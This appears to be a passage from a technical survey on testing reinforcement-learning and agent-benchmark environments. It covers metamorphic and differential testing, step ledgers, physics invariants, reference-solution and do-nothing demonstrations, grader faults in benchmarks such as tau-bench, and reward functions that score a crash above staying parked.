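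Even the mirror test misses Fault A on nine of the 70 shortest routes from the start to the goal. One of these nine goes three steps right, two down, one right and two down. Its correct cost is 3, so it is unsafe, but the faulty code records a cost of 1 for both the route and its mirror image.

Splitting the episode exposes Fault B only if the first part ends on a wet tile, because otherwise the omitted step carries no penalty. Two of the seven possible splits of the upper route meet this condition. No split of the lower route exposes the fault, because the only wet tile there is the goal.

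None of these tests exposes Fault C, because no run penalizes breaking the vase. A tester could require that removing the vase reduce the penalty for taking the lower route, but they would think of this only if they already knew that the vase should matter, since relations taken from a specification have the same gaps as the specification.

### Is it the environment or the agent?

Researchers have used metamorphic relations much more often to test agents than to test environments. The 18 papers in Mazouni and colleagues' review all concern the testing or verification of decision-making policies. For language models, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions seven relations that Xing and colleagues defined to check whether a model's safety behaviour stays consistent when its input changes in controlled ways. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation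 and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses symmetries. For example, an agent that has learned to move Pac-Man north in one situation should make the corresponding move when the situation is rotated.

Gross and colleagues built Gimitest, a tool that wraps an environment's `reset` and `step` functions so that testers can change the state at any point. In Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, they took starting positions that a trained policy could handle and made them easier by tilting the pole less. They counted a bug in the policy whenever it failed from an easier position, and found over 100 bugs.

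Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations, most of them easier than the original games. In one variation of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still. Every type of agent they tested scored worse overall on the variations than on the original games.

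The games' source code isn't public, so Delfosse and colleagues made the variations by overwriting the game's memory as it ran. A drop in score could therefore mean they had broken the game. To check this, they had 128 people play 15 of the games and one variation of each, and people adapted far better than the agents. This is a sensible test of whether the games still worked, but a less fair comparison of adaptability, because people had 15 minutes to get used to the variation, while the agents had finished learning.

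When an agent test breaks a relation, the tester can check whether the environment is responsible by recording the agent's actions in the original run, transforming them as the relation requires, and replaying them without the agent. If the relation still breaks, the agent can't be the cause, so either the environment is faulty or the relation is invalid. If the relation holds, the agent must have acted differently in the second run. In Cart Pole, for example, many of the failures that Gross and colleagues found began with negative angles and positions. The physics should be the same on both sides, so replaying mirrored pushes would show whether the policy or the simulation is asymmetric. If the environment includes random events, the tester also has to keep those events the same in both runs or compare averages over many runs.

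The simulator itself can be at fault. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a search for traffic situations that make self-driving software misbehave. The search uncovered 34 bugs, three of which were in the simulator, CARLA, rather than in the driving software. Replaying the recorded runs helped to trace the bugs' causes. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a stricter approach, in which a failure counts against the driving system only if it also occurs in two other simulators.

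### Drones flying there and back

*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, by Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, describes an early test of the simulation and the control software together. A simulated drone flew between two platforms 100 metres apart, first one way and then the other.

With obstacles in the way, their relation required at least one avoidance manoeuvre in each direction. They had first planned to require the same number both ways, but realised that the drone could legitimately take a different path back. The drone most often made about 12 manoeuvres one way and 6 the other, so the stricter relation would have raised constant false alarms. But the weaker relation only counts manoeuvres, so it doesn't rule out collisions. The drone touched a parked fire truck twice because its flat sensor couldn't see the truck's full shape.

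Another relation applied to two drones flying separate paths without obstacles. Each drone had to fly the same distance in both directions, to within 1 metre, and take the same time, to within 3 seconds. The test failed once, when a drone took about 7 seconds longer in one direction. The researchers blamed an overloaded computer, raised the limit to 10 seconds and saw no more failures. That was a reasonable response to one false alarm, but the test can no longer detect a real delay of 7 seconds. They had measured time on an ordinary clock. Simulated time would have been better because it shouldn't depend on how busy the computer is.

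The most important bug appeared after a drone avoided an obstacle. The drone began to register distant waypoints as reached, and then landed. In a safety evaluation, this could count as a completed flight without a collision. One of the control software's developers suggested that the drone stop pursuing waypoints while it avoids an obstacle, and after this change the researchers couldn't reproduce the bug.

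The fault was in the drone's control software, so the study is only indirect evidence about testing simulators. The researchers noticed much of the odd behaviour by reading logs and watching flights, not because a metamorphic relation failed. They didn't inject any faults, so the study can't show what share of faults their relations would catch.

Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, did measure this for relations written by a language model. Their system read the specification of a simulated oil cooler for a ship's engine and produced about 56 tests per session in roughly 16 minutes. On average, 26% of the tests failed, or about 14 per session. The researchers consider the simulation correct, so these failures count as false alarms. The rate varied from 8% to 47% across ten sessions with identical settings.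 Many of the failures came from tolerances and timing, as in the drone study. For example, a temperature first moved in the expected direction but then settled at a value that failed the test.

The tests that passed on the original simulation caught 56% of injected errors. However, the researchers altered the recorded outputs instead of the simulation's code, so this result doesn't show how many real bugs the tests would find. A bug in the code can be much harder to detect because a test must first trigger it, while the altered outputs already contained errors.

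### Six rules for simulated tools

The best measurements for language-model environments come from the tool checker that Bellibatlu and colleagues used in their audit of four benchmarks. A person or a language model writes each tool's contract. The checker takes inputs from the environment's starting data, runs each one in a fresh copy, and applies six rules to the results. To see how well they work, the researchers injected faults into real tools:

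| Rule | The checker reports a fault if | Faults injected | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phantom Effect** | The tool reports success without the promised effect | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| **Unenforced Precondition** | The tool gives no error, or changes the state, although a stated condition isn't met | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| **Ignored Argument** | The state is the same whatever the value of an argument that should matter | 21 | 4 | 12 |
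| **Partial Effect** | Some promised effects happen and others don't | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| **Invariant Break** | Permitted calls leave the environment in a state that should be impossible | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Reset Leak** | The state after a reset differs from the starting state | none | – | – |

The other seven injected faults caused errors or couldn't be tested. Bellibatlu and colleagues call the rules for ignored arguments and partial effects "metamorphic relations in all but name". The rule for ignored arguments clearly fits that description, since the checker makes the same call with different values and requires different results. The rule for partial effects is closer to an ordinary check of one call against its description.

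In a combined test on these tools and a set of toy ones, all 25 of the checker's flags were correct. This implies, with 95% confidence, that at least 87% of its flags on such faults are right. But it wrongly flagged two of five harmless cases that the researchers had designed to look like faults. It passed one and couldn't test the other two.

Both false alarms came from the rule for ignored arguments. In one, the checker set a reservation's baggage to the number of bags it already had. In the other, it booked a hotel with the same date written with and without seconds. In both cases the state correctly stayed the same, but the rule flags an unchanged state whether the code ignored the argument or the two values meant the same thing. The five cases were deliberately difficult, so two in five isn't an estimate of the usual false alarm rate. The false alarms show that a person has to read the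 code before reporting a fault.

### Why the checker missed so much

Of the 44 injected faults with a clear result, the checker caught 11 and missed 33. Only two of the misses happened because no rule in the contract covered the fault. In another 29, a suitable rule existed, but none of the inputs in a separate, fixed set made the faulty tool behave differently from the original.

A metamorphic rule can detect a fault only if the checker tries an input where the fault changes the result, and the checker tries only a few inputs for each rule. It could catch tau2-bench's missing check for an active phone line because the starting data happened to include a suspended line. To catch a fault that appears only after an unusual series of calls, it would need an input that the starting data doesn't contain. If a fault affects one input in a hundred, ten random inputs will miss it about 90% of the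 time, and a 95% chance of catching it requires about 300.

Bellibatlu and colleagues had planned to add tool calls recorded from real runs, which would have covered more situations, but they haven't built this part of the checker yet. They think its absence may explain the 29 misses. Some of the 29 edits may also have been harmless, and so not real faults. If all of them were harmless, the checker caught 11 of 15 real faults, or 73%, instead of 25%.

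Better inputs wouldn't catch every fault. In another test, the researchers made random edits to the toy tools without regard to the six rules. The edits changed a tool's behaviour in 229 cases, and the checker missed 225 of them. In 119 of those, no part of the contract covered the change, and in 86 the inputs didn't reach the fault. The remaining 20 crashed the checker. The 225 probably overstates the checker's weakness, because the researchers used only one simple rule to decide which behavioural changes counted, but a contract clearly leaves out much of what a tool does.

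A pass is therefore weak evidence that a tool works correctly. If 20% of tools are faulty, and the checker catches a quarter of those and raises no false alarms, a tool that passes still has a 16% chance of being faulty.

The checker found a fault nobody had suspected in a blind audit of 12 AgentDojo tools, 11 of which the researchers knew nothing about in advance. Of those 11, eight passed, two couldn't be tested, and one, the calendar tool that still displays cancelled events, failed. A simpler scan of the source code missed the fault.

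Otherwise, reading the code was more productive. The researchers had found seven of the eight faults in their main audit by reading, and the simple scan for patterns such as commented-out checks had found the eighth. The scan flagged 14 of 17 known fault locations and raised nine false alarms. This result overstates how well the scan works, because the researchers had designed several of its patterns around faults they already knew. The checker is probably most useful for confirming a suspected fault, since it produces a specific call and the resulting state as proof.

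### No tests of established safety suites

There appears to be no published metamorphic test of Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium or any other established suite for safe reinforcement learning. Among benchmarks for language-model agents, the audit of AgentDojo's tools comes closest to one. Chen, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, also audit agent-safety benchmarks, but they look for unsafe situations that the benchmarks leave out and don't check whether the environments' code works correctly. They report that such situations accounted for more than 20% of the unsafe behaviour they uncovered.

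Related work on physics engines suggests that testing the suites would be worthwhile. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) tested four engines, including Google's Brax and NVIDIA's Warp but not MuJoCo, which Ant uses. It ran 10,000 inputs in each of eight settings and found 5,932 that led to wrong simulations, though many of these may share a cause. One of its relations requires that two different starting states never lead to the same final state. This holds only without friction, so it couldn't be used on a robot that drives or walks.

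A suitable metamorphic relation would have easily exposed some of the known problems in the safety suites. Placing a low object in front of a robot should change its lidar reading, but Ji and colleagues found that it didn't in Safety Gym's natural lidar. Testers could next mirror a layout of hazards and vases, as long as they also mirrored the robot's starting velocity and the direction of each turn. Rounding errors can grow quickly after a collision, so it would be best to compare many short runs and allow a small tolerance.

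## Differential testing of environments

Differential testing looks for disagreements between versions that should match. A tester can compare two implementations of one task, two releases of one simulator, or two records of one run. For example, if a logger counts every collision twice, mirroring and splitting can't expose the bug, but a second, correct logger would record 13 collisions where the first records 26.

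Suppose a second programmer writes the 5×5 grid from the written rules without seeing the original code. On the upper route, the new version records a cost of 3, while the old code records 1 with Fault A and 2 with Fault B. Fault B causes a disagreement on all 70 shortest routes, because they all end on the wet goal. Fault A causes a disagreement on only 30, because the other 40 avoid the four tiles that the two versions treat differently. A tester who tried only those 40 routes would miss Fault A. The new version also has Fault C, because the rules that both programmers followed don't mention the vase.

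### Two implementations of one task

Researchers often rewrite environments to make them faster, and can then test the new version against the original. *EnvPool* (Weng, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a C++ engine that runs many standard tasks. On a large machine it produces about a million Atari frames per second, roughly 15 times as many as the usual Python implementation. The paper calls this a "pure speedup without cost" because agents learned as much from the same amount of experience as they did in Gym, but successful training is weak evidence that the new version matches the original.

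EnvPool's current tests are much stricter. The project tells contributors to pin the exact version of the original environment, start both implementations in the same state and send both the same actions. The test then compares the observations, rewards, end flags and extra information at every step. Contributors may copy the state from one implementation to the other at the reset, but not again during the run. Copying it at every step could hide errors that build up slowly, such as a timer that runs slightly too fast.

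For highway-env, a driving simulator, EnvPool requires an exact match on the field that records whether the car has crashed. This check is particularly valuable because a safety evaluation would probably use that field as a cost.

Testers have to eliminate differences that are not bugs before they can see the bugs. EnvPool's version of *Minigrid*, a family of grid worlds, uses a different random number generator from the original, so in tasks with moving obstacles the same seed moves them differently. EnvPool therefore checks those tasks by replaying transitions. In the game Craftax, EnvPool normally resets on the step after an episode ends, whereas the official version resets on the last step. A tester who overlooked this would find the two records misaligned from the second episode onwards.

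These tests don't compare the behaviour of Pusher-v4, the task in which the arm passed through the cylinder under MuJoCo 3.0. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* explains that Gymnasium's version does not start under MuJoCo 3 or later. EnvPool still offers the task using MuJoCo 3.6, but its test checks at most that the two versions have the same observation and action spaces. It is unclear whether EnvPool's version has the collision problem, but replaying pushes recorded under MuJoCo 2 would show whether the cylinder still moves.

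This kind of test also requires the new version to copy the old one's bugs. Under MuJoCo 2.0, Ant-v3 returned 84 zeros for the contact forces, so a new version that returned the real forces would fail the test.

### Finding the cause of a difference

Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had a language model translate five environments into faster code. They compared the translations with reference versions to find the model's mistakes. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, comparing whole runs wasn't enough. One error was a wrong sign in a force, but the comparison showed only that the two runs drifted apart. After 42 rounds of corrections, the model still hadn't produced a working translation.

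They then added tests of individual components, such as whether the matrix that describes the robot's mass was symmetric, as it must be. With these tests, the translation succeeded in five rounds. They tried each method only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the explanation is convincing. On Pong, a much simpler game, whole-run comparison succeeded in 15 rounds and the full set of tests in 13.

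Comparing each reward term separately can also help locate a fault. UniLabSim's *Reward Parity Across Backends* recommends looking for the first frame at which a reward term differs between two simulators. If a term is zero in only one of them, that simulator probably doesn't provide something the term depends on. A comparison of MuJoCo 1.5 and 2.0 would have shown this pattern in Ant's contact cost.

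Karten and colleagues also trained agents in one version and tested them in both. They set a margin in advance and counted the versions as equivalent if a statistical test showed that the scores differed by less than the margin. All five environments passed, according to the paper, but one HalfCheetah result doesn't support this. Agents trained in the new version averaged 1,026 points there and 1,133 in the reference version, and a gap of 107 points can't establish equivalence within the margin of 100. The gap doesn't prove that the versions differ either, because scores varied by about 600 points between the ten seeds.

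### Two records of one run

A tester can also compare the environment with the trainer (the software that collects experience and updates the agent) instead of with a second environment. Both handle the same observations, actions and rewards, so if they record different values for the same step, something went wrong between them.

Gou and Lu, who compiled the list of silent faults in widely used training software, measured how well this works. They trained agents on Pendulum, HalfCheetah, Pusher and Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot. They injected 21 kinds of fault (23 on Hopper) into the data passing between the environment and the trainer, and two more into the trainer's log. Some faults replaced an observation, action or reward with zero or with the value from the previous step. Others rounded numbers, falsely signaled the end of an episode or reported a time limit as a termination.

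Each fault changed a single value in the whole run, 1% of the values it could reach, or all of them. The Pendulum experiments also included rates of 0.1% and 10%. With three random seeds for each combination, there were 900 runs with faulty data.

The first attempt to detect the faults used learning curves. One check flagged a run if its score had not improved by a fixed amount during training. A second flagged a run if its final score was more than three standard deviations from the average of ten correct runs. Unless every value was wrong, the first check rarely worked and the second caught at most 21%.

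| Task | Caught by the first check when every value was wrong | Median change in final score from one wrong value | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pendulum** | 43% | 15 | 11 |
| **HalfCheetah** | 35% | 85 | 146 |
| **Hopper** | 48% | 197 | 259 |
| **Pusher** | 33% | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The last two columns show why the curves are so uninformative at low doses. A single wrong value changes the course of training about as much as a new random seed does.

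Testing the finished agents in a correct environment also detected few of the faulty runs. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both curve checks, 723 produced agents that scored no more than three standard deviations below the correct runs, and some may have scored above them. This is fairly reassuring about the agents, but it doesn't make the records of those runs accurate.

The clearest example is the fault that set every reward to zero. On Pendulum and Pusher, 0 is the best possible return, so the agents looked perfect in the logs. The Pendulum agents scored between −1,196 and −1,639 when Gou and Lu tested them properly. The curve checks caught this fault on Pendulum because the score started at 0 and never improved, but the final scores alone would have misled a reader. A safety cost stuck at zero would be harder to catch, because a good agent in an easy task might also cause no violations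 from the start.

The direct comparison uses a pair of recorders, called a step ledger, with one around the environment and the other around the trainer's interface. On the three tasks where it was used, the ledger caught the fault in all 585 faulty runs and identified the first wrong value. It raised no alarm in 81 runs whose transmitted data was correct. On Pendulum, it added a median of 3% to the training time.

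The perfect detection rate is unsurprising because, as Gou and Lu point out, every injected fault was by definition a difference between the two records, so a complete comparison had to find it. The experiment is better evidence that the method takes little effort and works in practice. The method needs no correct run for comparison, and it also caught all 21 faults in a trial where the environment ran on a laptop and the trainer on another machine.

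One of two other comparisons checked whether the agent's final network was identical, byte for byte, to the network from a correct run with the same seed. The two networks differed in 888 of the 900 faulty runs. In the other 12, the fault had altered the last observation before Hopper fell over. The trainer never used that observation, because a fall terminates the episode. The step ledger flagged those 12 runs too, which shows that a real difference between the records may have no effect on the agent.

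The other, simpler comparison checked only the number, length and total reward of episodes, recorded at the environment. It caught both log faults and most of the changed rewards, but missed altered observations and actions. It would have exposed the Gymnasium log that dropped the first reward of most episodes.

A step ledger can't detect an error inside the environment. It would have missed Ant's zero contact forces because both records would have contained the same zeros. The study also covers only one training algorithm and four tasks with frequent rewards, and Gou and Lu caution that undetected faults might do more damage to agents in other settings. For safety work, the most important gap is that they injected no faults into `info`, the field for extra information. Safety Gym returns its cost there, so a step ledger used in a safety evaluation needs to compare this field.

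The same approach works for language-model agents, and is how Liu found the grader's actions in HAL's archives.

### Two releases and an equation

Comparing releases can show whether an update changed an environment. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, compared releases on a large scale. They first tested their methods on 15 faults injected into two simple simulated robots: Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upwards, and Reacher, a two-link arm that has to touch a target. The faults included wrong masses and lengths, a missing term in the equations of motion, a cruder method of calculating each step, and swapped observations.

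The paired comparison started the correct and faulty versions from identical states and checked for differences between their observations. It detected all 15 faults, even with added measurement noise. But it couldn't identify which physical constraint was broken, because a fault such as a wrong mass soon affects every number in the observation.

Invariants can show this. An invariant is an equation that must hold whatever the agent does, or in some cases as long as it does nothing. Reacher's links have lengths of 0.1 and 0.11. If the joint angles are θ₁ and θ₂, the position of the fingertip is

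x = 0.1 cos θ₁ + 0.11 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = 0.1 sin θ₁ + 0.11 sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Each observation includes the sine and cosine of both angles, the target's position, and the fingertip's position relative to the target. A tester can therefore check both equations from a single observation, without a second simulator.

Suppose θ₁ is 0° and θ₂ is 90°. The fingertip should be at x = 0.1 and y = 0.11. One injected fault makes the second link 0.13 long, which puts the fingertip at y = 0.13, so the second equation is off by 0.02. The first equation still holds in this pose because the second link points straight up and adds nothing to x, but it would fail in other poses. sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 holds for both joints in every pose, which suggests that the angle readings are fine and the arm's geometry is wrong.

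Without noise, the invariants detected all 15 faults and identified the broken constraints each time. With noise, they did this for 12, so the paired comparison was better at detection. For the seven faults that consisted of one wrong constant, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael could also identify the constant and its faulty value when there was no noise.

The researchers' method for handling the equations uses advanced algebra, but testers may not need it. A standard statistical test, applied to the amounts by which each equation failed, identified the broken constraints for 14 of the 15 faults, so most of the benefit came from having the right equations.

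The perfect score also depends on the choice of faults. Every fault on the list breaks at least one of the known equations, but a bug in the reward or cost formula would not. The method also found no usable invariants for Hopper or HalfCheetah, where feet strike the ground. This greatly limits its use for safety, because many safety costs count collisions.

### What 350 comparisons found

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael then compared 350 pairs of published releases across 11 environments, using the same starting states and actions for both releases in each pair. They found no evidence that the simulated physics had changed. In the 275 pairs that didn't involve MuJoCo, every number matched bit for bit. To check that the comparison could detect a change, they altered one of the masses in Gymnasium's Acrobot by 30%, and the difference was obvious.

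This result is reassuring about those environments, but it doesn't conflict with the bugs in Ant and Pusher, because the MuJoCo part of the study covered only Reacher and two tasks that involve balancing poles on a cart. A similar comparison had already revealed Pusher's lost collisions.

The study also found a small bug in Reacher. After each step, the environment reads the joint angles from the updated state but the fingertip's position from a slightly earlier stage of the calculation, so the two don't quite match. The error is typically about 6 × 10⁻⁹, far too small to affect results, and one extra call to update the position removed it. In a simulator with longer steps and faster robots, the same mistake could give an agent a noticeably outdated distance to a hazard.

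All six MuJoCo configurations in the study had this bug, so comparing them couldn't have revealed it. The researchers noticed it because, in the same observation, the fingertip equations were about nine orders of magnitude less accurate than the rule for sines and cosines. Their automatic test would have missed the bug because the test ignores errors below 10⁻⁸.

### Rounding errors and chaos

Two releases of a simulator can give different results even if nobody has changed the physics. Computers round the result of every operation, so the order of operations matters. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. According to Gymnasium, MuJoCo's exact behaviour changes slightly between versions for this reason.

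In most of the tasks Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared, such differences stayed below 10⁻¹⁴. InvertedDoublePendulum, in which a cart balances two poles joined end to end, is chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly. Thirteen pairs of releases differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step. In the pair the paper traces in most detail, the difference grew to about 5 × 10⁻⁹ by step 100 and 0.06 by step 400. A tester who looked only at the end of the run would have concluded that the physics had changed.

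The researchers therefore judged each pair by its first step, where a wrong constant should already be visible. This is sensible for constants but would miss bugs that appear only later, such as a failed collision or a wrong time limit. A tester could save many states along a run, restart both versions from each one and compare a single step. This covers more situations and keeps rounding errors from growing, but it can miss the slowly accumulating errors that EnvPool's uninterrupted runs are meant to catch. It makes sense to use both methods.

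Testers must also decide how large a difference to tolerate. Karten and colleagues required exact matches in their four games but accepted differences of up to 0.001 in HalfCheetah. A tolerance is harder to apply to safety costs, which often jump from 0 to 1. If a robot stops at the edge of a hazard, a rounding error can put it inside in one version and outside in the other. When the costs differ, testers should therefore compare the robot's positions too. If the positions are almost identical and lie on the edge of the hazard, rounding is the likely cause. If the robot is well inside the hazard in both versions, one of them has a bug.

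### Deciding which version is wrong

A disagreement between versions of an environment doesn't show which version is at fault. *RFW-W* (2026) reports a test of 2,257 simulated objects in four physics engines: PyBullet, MuJoCo, Genesis and Isaac Sim. Each object fell from three heights in five orientations, and passed or failed depending on how often it met limits on movement, rotation and sinking into other surfaces. All four engines gave the same verdict for 80.77% of the objects, leaving about 434 whose verdict depended on the engine.

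If this had been a safety test, almost one object in five would have been safe in one simulator and unsafe in another. The engines may legitimately approximate contact in different ways, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that any of them has a bug. A majority vote wouldn't show whether one does, either. MuJoCo and Genesis agreed on 94.2% of the objects, more than any other pair, but two engines can agree because they make the same approximation. Dropping some of the real objects would provide better evidence.

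Two versions can also agree because they share a bug. For one environment, a card game, Karten and colleagues collected the rules from the web, wrote a Python version, and had a model translate it into faster code. Comparing the two versions shows only whether the translation is faithful. If the Python version implemented a rule incorrectly, a faithful translation would contain the same mistake. In an early attempt, the model applied rules from a different card game, and catching this required checks against the actual rules and tests of individual components.

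Combining differential and metamorphic testing can help decide which side is at fault. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses this combination to compare versions of self-driving software in the simulator CARLA. Comparing two versions in the same traffic scene shows whether they behave differently, but not which one is safer. The method therefore also changes the scene in a way that should have a predictable effect on the driving, and searches for cases where one version breaks the expected relation much more severely than the other. In experiments with the driving system InterFuser, it found a larger number of distinct, severe differences than simpler search methods.

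Yousefizadeh and colleagues test the driving software and take the simulator as given, but the idea also works for environments. On the 5×5 grid, the code with Fault A and the independent version disagree about the upper route. Only the first breaks the mirror relation, so it must be wrong. For Fault B, splitting the route after its third step identifies the faulty code in the same way.

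## Testing with demonstrations and reference solutions

Metamorphic and differential testing both rely on the written rules, so neither exposes Fault C, the missing penalty for breaking the vase. In demonstration-based testing, a person judges beforehand what score a run deserves. If that person cares about the vase, the test can reveal that the designers forgot to write the penalty.

### What each demonstration should score

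| Demonstration | Score it should get | What a wrong score can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference solution** | Full marks | The task is impossible, or the grader rejects correct work |
| **Agent that does nothing** | A fail on the task | The grader gives marks for no work |
| **Careful scripted policy** | No cost | The environment raises false alarms |
| **Known-unsafe policy** | Flagged as unsafe | The environment loses or ignores costs |
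| **A person's example of unacceptable behaviour** | Unacceptable | The written rules leave something out |

Unlike the known-unsafe policy, which deliberately breaks a written rule, the person's example may not break any, so it can reveal a specification error.

Safety benchmarks most need demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. In the formula for the reported unsafe rate, safe demonstrations test w, the share of safe runs wrongly recorded as unsafe, and unsafe demonstrations test s, the share of unsafe runs recorded as unsafe. If a bug keeps the collision cost at zero, a careful robot still gets its correct cost of 0 and the reference solution earns full marks, so neither reveals the bug. A robot scripted to drive into a wall reveals it by crashing and getting a cost of 0. If the environment flags 30 out of 30 independent unsafe demonstrations, s is at least about 90% with 95% confidence, though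 only for the kinds of unsafe behaviour in the demonstrations.

Tests with reference solutions and do-nothing agents are easier to find in practice. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on construction finance, such as coding invoices across several business programs. Its reference solutions scored 1.0 on all forty tasks, and an agent that made no tool calls scored 0. The paper concludes that no task can be solved by accident, but the second result only rules out passing by doing nothing. A do-nothing agent would have revealed that τ-bench passed empty responses, but it wouldn't catch a grader that accepts any payment of the right amount, even one sent to the wrong recipient.

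*EmbodiedLab* (2026) uses a more demanding trivial agent, one that always submits the best fixed guess. The tasks require agents to work out unknown quantities by experimenting with simulated instruments, and the developers calculated that this guess would pass without an experiment in 4% of cases on average. Their reference solution has no access to the hidden quantities and takes every reading from the instruments, so its success is good evidence that an agent could do the task.

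Many reference solutions don't meet that standard. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) warns against solutions that just state the answer, such as an encryption task's solution that has the key written into it. These solutions show that the grader accepts the answer, but the task may still be impossible.

### Demonstrations on the grid

Three demonstrations are enough to expose all three faults in the 5×5 grid. The careful route avoids the vase by going down column 1 to row 4, right along row 4, and down to the goal. Its correct cost is 1 because the goal is wet. All three versions of the code below contain fault C. Bold marks the results that contradict the judgement.

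| Demonstration | Judgement made beforehand | Code as specified | With Fault A | With Fault B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful route** | Cost 1, safe | 1, safe | **3, unsafe** | **0, safe** |
| **Upper route** | Cost 3, unsafe | 3, unsafe | **1, safe** | **2, safe** |
| **Lower route, through the vase** | Unacceptable | **1, safe** | 3, unsafe | **0, safe** |

The careful route exposes Fault A because it crosses two dry tiles that the faulty code treats as wet. It also ends on a wet tile, which exposes Fault B only if the tester knows the exact cost, because costs of 0 and 1 both count as safe. With the upper route, the tester can detect both faults from the safe or unsafe verdict alone.

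The lower route would expose Fault C if the rest of the code matched the specification, but Fault A hides it. The faulty code correctly labels the route unsafe, but it does so because of the dry tiles in column 1. To avoid missing Fault C, a tester can compare the lower route with the careful route, which differs mainly in going around the vase. With Fault A, both routes get a penalty of 3, so breaking the vase evidently adds nothing. An unsafe demonstration is therefore much more informative when paired with a similar but harmless one.

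### How well known answers catch grader faults

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, measured how well such demonstrations catch faults in a grader. Chen made 21 faulty versions of τ-bench's grader and tried each on the airline tasks, the retail tasks and a small artificial set. The fault visibly changed the grader's behavior in 57 of the 63 combinations, and eight checks together caught 54 of those. Three of the checks used known answers, and the others tested things such as whether grading changed the database.

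One known-answer check ran an agent that did no work and another that said the right things to the customer without making the required changes. Both should fail, and this check caught 15 faults that every other check missed. Submitting a correct answer in a different accepted format caught another five. Running the reference solution caught none that the other checks missed, partly because a grader that passes everything also passes the reference solution. It would probably have done better if more of the injected faults had made the grader too strict.

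Even the full set of demonstrations missed a weakness in τ-bench's grader, which looks for required numbers anywhere in the agent's reply. If the correct figure is 54, a reply of 540 passes. The demonstrations didn't reveal this because none of them gave an answer that was nearly right. In a medical benchmark, the same weakness could pass an agent that recommended ten times the correct dose.

A do-nothing run also illustrates a fault that had distorted Chen's own results. τ-bench's grader carries out the reference solution in the agent's database and doesn't restore the database afterwards. This doesn't affect τ-bench's own score, because the grader records the agent's result first. But Chen's harness graded each run again after it ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself. As a result, an agent passed a run that Chen constructed in which it said goodbye without changing anything.

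When Chen used a clean database to replay the agents' actions from 4,320 saved runs, the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first to third among four agents, though its original lead was too small to be meaningful. The verdict on a reference solution could not have revealed this fault, because the right database and the wrong one were identical.

Chen could not apply the method to AppWorld, another agent benchmark, because outside testers can't reconstruct the final state of the benchmark's reference solutions from its records. Developers who want others to check their graders need to make that state available.

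### Demonstrations that all take the same path

A demonstration can expose only the faults it reaches. If each independent demonstration reaches a fault with probability p, the probability that n of them all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02 and n = 50, the chance that every demonstration misses the fault is 36%. Reducing it to 5% takes 149 demonstrations. Reaching a fault doesn't always reveal it, as with Fault B on the careful route, so p should be the probability that a demonstration both reaches the fault and changes an output that the tester checks.

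The formula also assumes that the demonstrations are independent, and reference solutions often aren't. Bellibatlu and colleagues had planned to replay agents' runs but had none available offline, so they replayed ten of tau2-bench's reference solutions instead, five for each of the benchmark's two confirmed tool faults. They replayed each solution with both the faulty tool and a repaired one. None of the ten solutions reached either fault, so no verdict changed.

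The tool for adding mobile data has a fault that more replays would not have revealed, which is that it also adds data to suspended lines. The reference solutions to 1,120 tasks use this tool, but they all make the same call, to an active line, so replaying all of them is no more likely to reveal the fault than replaying one.

The researchers therefore altered all 1,120 solutions so that they would reach the fault. At first they only suspended the line before the agent added the data. Repairing the tool changed the verdict in 312 tasks, but the other 808 failed with either version of the tool because the suspended line broke unrelated requirements. When the researchers also reactivated the line afterwards, the grader passed every run with the faulty tool and none with the repaired one, as described earlier. An unsafe demonstration should break one rule and meet every other requirement, or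 the grader may reject it for the wrong reason.

The same problem spoiled the test of the other fault, in which cancelling a flight doesn't release its seats. The researchers added a booking and a cancellation to the reference solutions of six tasks. All six failed with both versions, because the extra booking already made the database differ from the expected one.

The researchers made 1,120 altered runs, one for each task whose reference solution uses the data tool. They fixed this number before the test began, so it doesn't measure how many tasks the fault affected. If no agent ever adds data to a suspended line, the fault has changed no agent's score. The unanimous result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every altered run contained the same two extra actions.

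### Reward functions that prefer a crash

People can also judge a reward or cost function by comparing pairs of runs, which is often easier than giving each run a number. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this with published reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine of them, they could calculate the total reward of two simple runs, one where a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one where it stays parked.

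Almost anyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that crashes, but seven of the nine reward functions score the crash higher. It's easy to write such a function by accident. If a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a crash, crashing after a kilometre earns 900 points and staying parked earns none.

Ranking the two runs correctly is still not enough, because a reward function also determines how much risk is acceptable. Let G be the total reward of a run and q the share of trips that succeed. Driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

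q·G(success) + (1 − q)·G(crash) = G(parked)

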